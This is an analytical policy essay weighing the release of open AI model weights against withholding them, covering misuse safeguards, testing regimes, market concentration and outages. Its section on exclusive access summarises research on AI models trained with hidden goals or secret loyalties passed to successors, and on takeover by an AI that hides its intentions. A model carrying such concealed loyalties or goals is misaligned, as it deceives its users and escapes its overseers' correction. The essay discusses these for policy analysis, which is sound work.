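Brooks argued that this consensus will lead to "digital feudalism" if advanced models become as necessary as their makers predict. Workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to automate their work with tools they can only rent from a few companies. They won't be able to inspect a model for hidden faults before relying on it, or fully adapt it to their work, even though they know better than its maker what that work requires. They will also have to trust the provider's promises about privacy.

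As evidence of demand, Brooks noted that developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. But these model families generally trailed the best closed models, so the figures also show that developers can experiment a great deal without access to the weights of the most capable models.

Both the harm that Brooks feared and the protection that withholding offers depend on the capability lag. With the present lag, a business that refuses to rent gives up about three months of progress, and a developer that withholds its weights gives defenders about as much extra time. If the lag grew to two years, dependence would become much more serious, but withholding would also keep dangerous abilities from criminals for much longer.

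Brooks admitted that allowing developers to publish weights does not guarantee that the best models will be open. Training these models costs so much that perhaps only companies with other profitable businesses will give them away, and those companies may stop or attach restrictive licences. He still preferred promoting openness to accepting dependence on a few firms.

### Safeguards outside the model

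Brooks accepted that a closed model is harder to misuse than an equally capable open one, but objected to treating the developer's controls as the main defence against catastrophe. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media platforms can remove harmful content, and security companies can repair software flaws. Sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA can control access to the materials an attacker needs to make a weapon. These protections still work even if someone has removed a model's refusal training.

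How much harm results from losing a developer's safeguards depends on how strong the other protections are. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for a serious crime. The developer's safeguards stop 90% of them, and outside protections stop 90% of the rest, so ten succeed. Without the developer's safeguards, 100 succeed. If the outside protections instead stop 99.9%, losing the developer's safeguards raises the expected number of successful crimes only from 0.1 to 1. Both increases are tenfold, but the first adds 90 crimes and the second adds fewer than one.

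The argument that protections outside the model limit misuse is stronger for some crimes than for others. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill, and suppliers can refuse a suspicious order. A hacker may need only a computer and a target that has not fixed a known flaw. Criminals can also use AI to get past outside protections, such as a bank's checks, which would then stop fewer people.

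In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". The randomised biology trial of models from that summer did not contradict this, though it could have missed a modest effect. The claim is out of date for hacking, because anyone can now download GLM-5.3, which builds complete exploits. Brooks's general argument still holds, but supporting it now requires evidence that outside protections are adequate against such models.

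### The tests that Brooks would accept

Brooks accepted restrictions on technology that is designed for crime or has no other plausible use, and noted that governments already control exports of intrusion software. For general-purpose models, he would allow a restriction only if the risk was unacceptable and less burdensome measures could not reduce it. Regulators would have to consider how likely and severe the harm was, and how confident they were in that estimate.

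He would also accept some duties before release "if necessary". Frontier developers would get third-party evaluations, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and then document a release decision that took account of known and foreseeable risks. Brooks saw few good public-interest objections to this, and criticised large technology companies for resisting even weaker reporting rules. The July letter's signatories praised testing but proposed no such duties.

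These duties would give governments an early warning but no automatic veto. After a worrying evaluation, a developer could record its reasons and publish the weights anyway, unless the government could show that the risk met Brooks's test for a restriction. Under CFG's tiers, by contrast, a model above the danger threshold stays restricted until there is evidence that it is safe.

Brooks wanted to weigh "proven risks against countervailing benefits", which requires proof of the risks but not of the benefits. The digital feudalism he warned about was also a forecast, and he had no better proof of it than others had of catastrophic misuse. A consistent standard would consider how confident anyone can be in either prediction.

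### Evidence, freedom and fairness

Many of the premises behind releasing by default are empirical: that open models help defenders more than attackers, that outside protections hold against people who use the models, and that release spreads power rather than merely creating more customers for a few chip and cloud companies. These premises may or may not be true, and the answers could differ between hacking and biology or change with each generation of models.

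Other premises concern freedom. Brooks compared AI with speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which he thought nobody should restrict without specific and compelling evidence of harm. On this view, people should not need a company's permission to study, change or keep a tool they depend on, even if the company treats them well. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

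Some arguments for release concern fairness. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a world in which the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a handful of secretive laboratories. Brooks complained that licensing and liability rules favour closed developers, which can comply more easily because they control how people use their models. Whether such rules are unfair depends partly on whether open developers' lack of control leads to more harm. If it does, the heavier burden on them reflects a real difference.

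Evidence about misuse bears less directly on these values. If attackers turn out to benefit more than defenders, someone who supports release because it helps defenders should reconsider, but someone who supports it for the sake of freedom could accept that finding and still think the extra risk worth bearing, as people do with other liberties. However, the people who would bear the risk are often not the ones who wanted the weights. A small clinic that has never used an open model can still lose its patient records to an attacker who uses one, and its patients also have a claim to fairness.

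## The case for having no default: testing, tiers and waiting for warning signs

Advocates of withholding want evidence that a very capable model is safe before anyone publishes it, while advocates of release want evidence that it is dangerous before anyone forbids its release. Some people reject both presumptions. They would test each model and act on the results, or monitor the whole field and step in when a danger reaches a set level, or leave open models alone until something goes wrong. Each of these policies still has to specify whether a model's weights are public or private while the evidence is missing or unclear.

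### Testing every sufficiently capable model

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open-weights letter, Anthropic published a statement in which Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost only the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

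Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights hardly affect that danger, since the worst model might be one that a government trained secretly for its army. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may make this second danger worse, but that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

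He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. He argued that whether open models are riskier, and whether anyone can reduce the risk, should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

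Mandatory testing before release keeps every covered model private until the tests are finished. If they take a few weeks, that is a small concession to withholding. What happens to a model that fails matters much more, and Amodei did not say. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complained about this in August. Amodei had praised only open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. It happened much sooner. In September, Anthropic's testers found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in building exploits, but anyone could already download it, so the results did not affect its release.

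Some critics say Amodei's programme amounts to a ban on open models. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), accused Anthropic of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good, and Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, made a similar complaint. They are partly right, because most of the best open models are Chinese, so measures that slow Chinese developers also slow open models, and Amodei counted this as an indirect benefit of chip controls. But forbidding models that fail a test is different from forbidding all open models, provided that some very capable open models could pass. CFG, whose tiers tie openness to evidence of safety, conceded that some models might never qualify.

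Anthropic also has a large financial stake in closed models and has never released an open one. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Mandatory tests would apply to its models too, but a company of that size can afford them, and it can point to safeguards that an open developer cannot maintain after release.

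The design of the test could therefore favour either hosted or open models, even if the law applied equally to both. If testers examine a hosted model with its filters and monitoring running, it may pass where an equally capable open model fails. If they measure only what a model can do without safeguards, both fail, and the host gets no credit for protections that work. Amodei left open which test to use.

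Test results will also often be unclear. The novice biology trial, for example, could have missed a modest benefit from AI help. A regulator who needs proof of danger would have let developers publish the models in that trial, and a regulator who needs proof of safety would not. To see what lies behind such a choice, suppose that testing leaves a probability p that a model is dangerous. Let H be the net harm of publishing the model if it is dangerous, and B the net benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Withholding is better on average when

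p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If H is nine times B, the regulator should withhold any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether to withhold the model, because they disagree about H and B. More testing might narrow the dispute over H. But B depends on how much harm withholding does, for example through outages or concentrated power, and tests of hacking or biology skills don't measure that.

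Amodei has since made testing part of a larger programme. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five of them, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories with employee-like access.

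### Monitoring, thresholds and the policymaking runway

The US government had studied the question two years before Amodei's statement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments for it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended no restrictions "at this time".

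NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would choose one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. An indicator might be a model capability or a condition in the world, such as how easily people can get the materials for a weapon. Once an indicator reached its threshold, officials would consider responses such as restricting access to weights, controlling the materials or strengthening the systems under threat.

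The leading closed models would give early warning, because open models tend to catch up with them. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway" and recommended that the government measure it. It also warned that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, since removing it afterwards may be impossible. Officials would therefore have to act when closed models became dangerous, before open models caught up.

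For building exploits, the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 was less than five months. In that time a government would have had to recognise the ability, decide that it crossed the threshold and impose a restriction. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks. A US restriction would also not have bound GLM-5.3's Chinese developer, Z.ai. NTIA noted that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not restrict weights too, and Amodei thinks that testing has to be global to be effective.

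NTIA's plan favoured release, though it looks neutral. Developers could publish until officials found that the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. A policy that maximised expected net benefit would restrict a model if the risks were even slightly larger. NTIA justified its demand for strong evidence by citing the burden that restrictions would place on open models. But most of that burden consists of lost benefits, which the comparison already counts. The extra margin may have been an allowance for error, in which case NTIA preferred permitting a harmful release to forbidding a useful one.

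NTIA's better argument was that prohibiting open models in 2024 would have left researchers knowing less about what people do with them. This argument is strong while models are weak, because researchers can learn from their use at little risk. It weakens as models improve, and NTIA itself observed that the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model.

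American policy since then has put the most capable closed models under review and left open ones out. A June 2026 executive order lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 4 August, describes the framework for these reviews. The White House asks developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills to submit them for testing, but exempts American open models. Submission is voluntary, though industry executives told the newspaper that skipping it would be risky. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders could not check where the threshold lay.

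Testing closed models first makes sense if officials use the results to prepare for open models with the same abilities. Otherwise the arrangement is backwards, because it exempts open models even though, unlike closed ones, they can't be withdrawn after release. Xinhua reported that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. But if a newly released model makes that jump, the review will begin after people have downloaded its weights.

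Measures against Chinese open models have been narrower than a ban. According to Zhou, by mid-October they were mainly limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and efforts to build up American competitors. None of these prevents a criminal from downloading a model. In September, Hedlin still thought surprisingly little attention had gone to what the government should do about increasingly capable open models.

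### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Alexander would leave open models alone for now, although he doubts that society can keep allowing them in the long run. He thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster that has not happened, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID pandemic. He therefore argues that campaigners should use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

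Alexander considers a takeover by superintelligent AI such a case, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think this applies to crime with open models. Either criminals will use the models for hacking and do billions of dollars in damage, leading governments to ban open models long before the internet collapses, or defenders with open models will cope and no ban will be necessary. Alexander would be surprised if defenders coped, but he thinks the benefits of open models, above all freedom from dependence on a few companies, justify giving their supporters a chance to be proved right.

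He makes a similar argument about biological weapons. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorist incidents is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. Someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might kill two, and Alexander expects governments to panic and ban open models at that point.

He also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time when AI doubles its deadliness and the time when AI multiplies it a thousandfold. A simple model shows how much depends on those two rates. If attempts occur at random, r times a year on average, the chance that none occurs during t years is

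e^(−rt).

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one serious attempt every two years on average and that the dangerous interval lasts six months. The chance of no warning is then about 78%. Alexander replies that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it raised the rate to two a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 37%. But an attack is a warning about open models only if investigators discover that the attacker used one, and no company keeps a record of what people ask a downloaded copy. If they discovered this half the time, the chance of no warning would rise to 61%.

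The median of zero deaths also doesn't rule out the rare worst case, which is what people fear. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker who switched from it to a contagious virus might have started a pandemic. Amodei worries that defences against a pandemic would take years to build.

Alexander's last reply is that hacking alone will alarm people enough. The autumn of 2026 offered a partial test. After a wave of critical software flaws in October and a theft of reportedly billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He also cited reports that emergency security teams were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. No ban on open models followed, but that does not refute Alexander, because neither event was clearly the work of someone using an open model.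 Still, people could easily disagree about whether the warning had come, so anyone who plans to wait for a sign would do well to specify it beforehand.

The warning also has to come early enough. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) points out that later safety improvements do not reach models already in circulation, and that help with a biological weapon could be as deadly in 2035 as it is today. A ban prompted by the first attack would stop new releases but leave the attacker's model available to the next attacker. Waiting is safe only if none of the models published before the ban takes effect can cause the catastrophe. That condition is much easier to meet in hacking than in biology, because defenders can repair the software flaws an old model finds and use newer models to look for more.

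After the warning, a government could still order cloud companies to stop running a model. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely than others to run in commercial data centres, and Kimi K3 is far too big for an ordinary computer. An order would stop many casual criminals from using it, but not a state or a well-funded group with its own hardware, and it would do little about smaller models.

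Alexander's policy is to release now and probably ban later, so it has a default and a condition for reversing it. His reasons also apply more to campaigners, who may sensibly save their influence for a fight they can win, than to developers, who need no political influence to withhold their own weights. If a company expects its model to cause the first small disaster, the public's failure to prepare does not justify releasing it.

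### Is the frontier the more urgent danger?

Alexander thinks open models add little to the risk of an AI takeover as long as closed ones stay about six months ahead. If the closed models are safe, they can help people prepare for dangerous open ones. danielms (2026) takes a more radical version of this view in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November. danielms argues that the urgent danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors until nobody can contain them, and that the remedy is for governments to stop frontier development, which does not require banning open models.

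In the post, danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Such a company benefits if governments regulate somebody else, so the argument has to be judged on its technical claims. According to danielms, current open models are not intelligent enough to improve themselves in this way and cannot work independently for long enough. Smaller laboratories could not use them to do so either, because the research takes enormous computing power. The leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and the gap is probably widening. This is compatible with the lag of about three months on general tests, because that figure leaves out unreleased models.

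If these claims are right, a government that can pass only one AI law should probably use it to regulate frontier AI. But the claims don't help us estimate how many hospitals criminals will attack with GLM-5.3, or decide whether Moonshot should publish its next model. Developers remain free to publish until someone answers those questions separately.

A halt at the frontier would also make open models more important. If a law stopped only today's leading companies, developers of open models would eventually catch up. That might take longer than the present lag suggests, because some of them may depend on distilling closed models, which would have stopped improving. Once they caught up, the law would have to stop them from training stronger models too. Legislators would then need to decide how capable a model may become before the halt applies, and whether the limit should be lower for a model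 whose weights anyone can download and train further.

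## Does withholding concentrate power, and does release spread it?

Supporters of release and careful advocates of withholding both worry about a few companies gaining too much power, but "power" can mean several things. Market power is the ability to set prices and terms because customers have no good alternative. Political power is influence over what people learn and how institutions work. Coercive power is the ability to force people to comply, for instance with weapons or by breaking into computer systems. A company can dominate a market without being able to coerce anyone, and publishing weights may weaken its market power without making a coup any harder.

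### How private weights lead to market power

A developer that keeps its weights private decides who may sell its model. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can host the model, and competition ties its price to the cost of renting those chips, as Taboga (2026) of Italy's central bank explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes), while OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1-preview, a closed reasoning model.

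Private weights don't give a company market power if another closed model is nearly as good. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much per million input tokens as Anthropic's Fable 5. Withholding matters more when few companies can train a competitive model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can afford to train one.

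A dominant provider can raise prices, forbid some uses of its model, or compete with its own customers. The market for coding assistants is an example of such competition. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that annual spending on the leading laboratories' own coding assistants grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all others grew to $10 billion. The laboratories' share of the market rose from less than a quarter to about 70%. Their assistants may simply be better, but independent products such as Cursor have relied on the laboratories' models, so they buy an essential input from their main competitors.

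### Where the 88% figure comes from

People who worry about concentration often cite the claim that three companies handle about 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a customer's software call a hosted model. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a Menlo Ventures report. In November 2025, Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 American decision-makers at companies that already used AI. Respondents estimated what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared them with published financial figures where it could.

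Anthropic's share was 40%, OpenAI's was 27% and Google's was 21%. Menlo described the total as a share of usage, but said in a footnote that the shares approximate dollars spent.

The 88% is now out of date. For its 2026 report, Menlo drew on a September survey of almost 400 American decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. This time the same three companies had 95% of the spending. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares:

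H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same H. Menlo's figures are equivalent to about three and a half such companies for 2025 and about two and a half for 2026.

Other surveys rank the companies differently. The venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents. Anthropic came well behind OpenAI and Google.

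| Source and date of survey | What it measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated spending on model APIs | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Estimated spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for building agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The surveys differ on which company ranks first, but the same three companies lead in each row. Their order has changed quickly. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of spending in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. This turnover makes a permanent monopoly look less likely, though customers have had few companies to choose from throughout.

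Open models' share depends even more on the measure. Menlo's 2026 estimates give them 4% of American businesses' spending on models but 19% of the tokens, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Among business customers of the data company Databricks, open models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models, reports in *State of AI 2026* (2026) that open models rose from 31% to 78% of tokens in a year, although closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money.

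Spending better indicates who can afford to train the next frontier model, while token counts are more useful for judging how much work customers could move elsewhere if a provider treated them badly. Judged by token counts, the leading companies' position is weaker than the 95% figure suggests.

### More competition among applications than among developers

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned from experts, called the effect of open releases on competition a key evidence gap. It considered release more likely to increase competition among companies that build applications, and found the effect on competition among model developers "more uncertain". The 2026 edition had a narrower scope, and its section on open weights did not return to the question.

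Release lets small companies build applications on models they could never have trained themselves. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was paying more for AI models than for its entire staff. In June 2026 it switched its default model from Claude to DeepSeek V4, which Lindy says cut the cost of running models by about 95% with no loss in success rate (凤凰网, *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸*, 2026).

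When a rival releases its model's weights, a new developer can study them and build on them instead of starting from nothing, but it then has to sell its own model to customers who can get a good one free. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research showing that, since 2023, the number of open models and of organisations making them has grown faster than for closed models. This is evidence that new developers are entering the field, but it doesn't show how many are near the frontier.

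Share prices suggest that a strong open release may hurt small developers more than large ones. Taboga found that shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17% in the days around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by 6.5%, and futures tied to Anthropic's expected share price fell by 1.8%. Taboga does not treat these falls as measurements of Kimi's effect, because they coincided with company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that large companies have more than their models. They also have distribution, data centres, bundled products and customers who trust their contracts, none of which a rival can download. Taboga concludes that open weights redistribute profits within the industry rather than eliminating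 them.

If so, open releases could produce thousands of new applications while leaving fewer independent companies able to train frontier models.

### Influence over information and institutions

Market power can turn into political power if the public and the government rely on the same few models. Suppose most voters ask one of three AI assistants about an election, and most ministries use the same three to draft advice. The company that hosts each assistant decides which questions it answers and how. The company can change those answers for every user overnight and see what people ask. Outsiders can notice the change, but without the weights they can do little to find out why it happened. A government that wants different answers needs to pressure only three companies.

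Public weights weaken this control. A newspaper or a ministry could keep its own copy of a model, and neither the developer nor a government pressuring the developer could alter that copy remotely. The copy would still have any slant from its training, but its owner could look for it and try to train it out.

Open weights could also help a government that wants to abuse its power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025, published by the research organisation Forethought) describes a scenario in which a popular president replaces government staff with AI systems that put presidential orders first. Until now, even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse or resign. As one safeguard, the paper proposes that AI companies write limits on government use into their contracts and enforce them technically, so that a leader acting alone cannot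 remove them. If the president could download an equally capable model and train it to obey, these limits would matter much less, and release would have shifted power from the companies to the president.

### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

Davidson and colleagues' argument about coercive power concerns AI far more capable than the models available when they published it in April 2025. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They argue that the danger comes from exclusive access, because if everyone had such systems, different groups could keep one another in check.

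Withholding weights is one way a small group could gain exclusive access to powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to keep the most powerful abilities, such as advanced hacking and military research, from the public for safety reasons. Access may then narrow within the company too. Security rules would exclude most employees, and once AI systems did the research, few human researchers would need access. Executives might demand unmonitored use because it made them more productive, and senior officials might do so on national security grounds. Eventually a handful of people could control abilities that others lacked and perhaps didn't know existed.

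Insiders would not need a large army to seize power. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and small forces have succeeded elsewhere when others did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues imagine a president who uses superior hacking tools to disable some of the military's robots and impose martial law with the rest. Withholding such tools is meant to reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders (the target risk), but it may increase the risk of misuse by insiders (the countervailing risk).

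A mild version of exclusive access has already occurred. Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone else had to rely on the company's good conduct until an open model came close to matching Mythos.

A separate danger is that a model could be secretly loyal, appearing to work for its users while serving someone else. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a chief executive orders an AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, and eventually one of them controls military equipment. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues still considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They expected it to become harder to catch as AI research was automated, because few humans would be watching the work.

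Publishing the weights would let more people search for secret loyalties, but that might not be enough, because inspectors may also need the training data and AI tools as good as the developer's. A conspirator would also have no reason to publish the model used in the plot. And a popular open model could carry a secret loyalty to its maker into thousands of products.

Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on several forecasts, and they acknowledge trends that point the other way. More than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Developers such as DeepSeek have caught up using relatively little computing power. Still, a harm this great should be taken into account even if it is unlikely.

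The argument works better against exclusive access than for open weights. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups, audit models for secret loyalties and guard against unauthorised use, including by their own executives. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. These remedies are forms of structured access, since a company could adopt them all without publishing any weights. However, a powerful leader might remove them, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

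### What downloading the weights does not provide

People who download a model still need the chips to run it on a large scale. Taboga reports that after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. The shortage of chips matters most for coercive power. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run millions of copies of a system as capable and efficient as a human expert. A city government with the same weights might be able to afford a few hundred.

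Ordinary use takes much less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). The number of companies hosting models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Release spreads the ability to use AI and to sell access to it much more than it spreads the ability to put a million copies to work on one project.

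Open models also trail the laboratories' internal ones, and a lag of months could become a much larger gap in ability if AI begins to do AI research on its own. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of AI research becoming fully automated. In that case, a developer four months behind would have a model three years behind in ability. Open models would then be a poor check on whoever automated AI research first, even if the open models' developers kept releasing on schedule.

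Developers that release weights may not keep doing so. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as a strategic choice that depends partly on a developer's competitive position, and Meta's recent history fits that view. Meta published no major new Llama model after April 2025, and open models' share of the American business market fell from 19% to 11% that year, which Tully and colleagues attribute partly to Llama's stagnation. In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights. By October it had released Muse Wonder, a stronger closed model, and three days after that release it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

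A company can also strengthen its position by releasing small open models that attract customers to its closed ones. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how developers may experiment with a company's lightweight open models and then return to a major paid platform for the finished product.

The supply of open models is also concentrated. In 2025, Chinese models made up about a tenth of American businesses' use of open models. By September 2026, they accounted for 89% of spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi models alone accounted for 61%, according to 岳. By the squared-share measure, this concentration is equivalent to having about two and a half equal-sized developers, the same as in the market as a whole.

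But Moonshot's 61% gives it less power than Anthropic gets from its 55%. Other companies can host Kimi, so Moonshot cannot set the price that every customer pays, and 凤凰网 reports that the money is going to companies other than the model developers. Moonshot's power comes from deciding whether to publish its next model. The Chinese government could also forbid publication, and the American government could make Chinese models hard to use. Avoiding dependence on three American companies currently requires a few Chinese companies to keep releasing their models for free.

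### How a trailing model limits a leading one

Supporters of release can reply that an open model doesn't have to be the best, or even widely used, to restrain the leading companies. Patience argues that open weights can set the price without winning market share. The July letter's signatories made a similar claim about competition.

Suppose a closed model is worth V to a customer for a given task, an open model is worth v, and running the open model costs c. The customer will pay for the closed model only if its price P satisfies

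P ≤ c + (V − v).

If the closed model is worth $10 to a customer, and the open one is worth $8 but costs $1 to run, the closed model's provider can charge no more than $3. Without any alternative, it could charge up to $10. If the open model falls further behind and is worth only $3, the limit rises to $8. When the open model cannot do a task, it places no limit on the price. A customer who could switch to an open model also has more leverage over other terms, such as whether the provider may keep the customer's data, restrict the customer's work or reserve the right to cut off access.

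Some customers have this option. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers and moved routine work such as code review away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. It cut its AI spending almost in half while its token use kept growing, according to 凤凰网.

It is harder to show that leading providers have lowered their prices in response. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, but the average can fall without any provider cutting its prices if customers move to cheaper models. In Taboga's price tables, the most expensive model cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025, and the most expensive in July 2026 cost $50. The later model was far more capable, so customers got more for their money, but competition from open models had not made frontier models cheap.

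Open models have not stopped customers from paying the leading laboratories, whose share of all business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in the year to September 2026, by Menlo Ventures' estimate. Patience reports that Anthropic told investors its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. That seems low for a monopolist, but a company with considerable pricing power can still have a small margin if it spends heavily on growth. Open models probably limit what providers can charge for routine work much more than what they can charge for the hardest tasks.

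The restraint on political power is weaker, because people have to notice that a model is misleading them before they have a reason to switch. The restraint on coercive power is weakest, because a government that relies on the second-best model to defend its networks may lose control of them, while a business that uses the second-best model may lose only a little quality.

### Observations that would settle the matter

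Researchers could test how each major open release affects prices by tracking the price of an unchanged closed model. They would need to include private discounts, which list prices may not show. If open models hold down providers' prices, discounts should appear soon after a release, mainly for work that the new model can do. If prices fall just as much after a rival releases a closed model, the cause is competition in general, and openness adds little. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were all released within four months, so researchers have several dates to compare.

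The number of modified models or new applications is a poor measure of market entry. A count of independent developers within, say, six months of the frontier would be more informative, along with a record of which ones started from someone else's weights and which gave up after a free rival appeared. If the count rose after a run of strong releases, that would answer the doubt in the first *International AI Safety Report*. If it fell while applications multiplied, Taboga's account of redistributed profits would look right.

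Researchers could use contracts to find out whether release changes more than prices. They could compare customers who can easily move to an open model with customers who cannot, and check which get better terms on data, permitted uses and notice before a model is withdrawn. It would be just as useful to study periods when open releases slow down. If terms worsen for customers who had been able to switch, the open models were protecting those customers even while few of them were using the models.

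Coercive power depends on what happens inside laboratories and governments, so none of this would reveal much about it. The relevant facts are how long a laboratory uses a model before anyone outside has one as capable, how many people can use it without monitoring, and how many suppliers provide an army's AI systems. If the laboratory's lead in ability grows while fewer people have unmonitored access, the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe is increasing, however many open models are available to everyone else.

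## Dependence on a few providers: outages, cut-offs and lock-in

A business that relies on a hosted model can lose it suddenly if the provider's systems fail, the provider withdraws or changes the model, or a government orders it offline. Lock-in develops more slowly, as the business builds so much of its data and daily work around one model that switching becomes impractical. Three companies receive about 95% of what American businesses spend on model APIs, so trouble at any of them affects many customers at once.

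### Outages

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* gives the times in US Eastern. Anthropic began investigating errors in Claude at 9:26 a.m., and the main incident ended at 12:16 p.m. xAI's Grok had problems from 9:30 a.m. until shortly after 1 p.m. OpenAI opened an incident for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex at 10:43 a.m. and declared it resolved at 12:55 p.m. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for about an hour and a half. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a fault.

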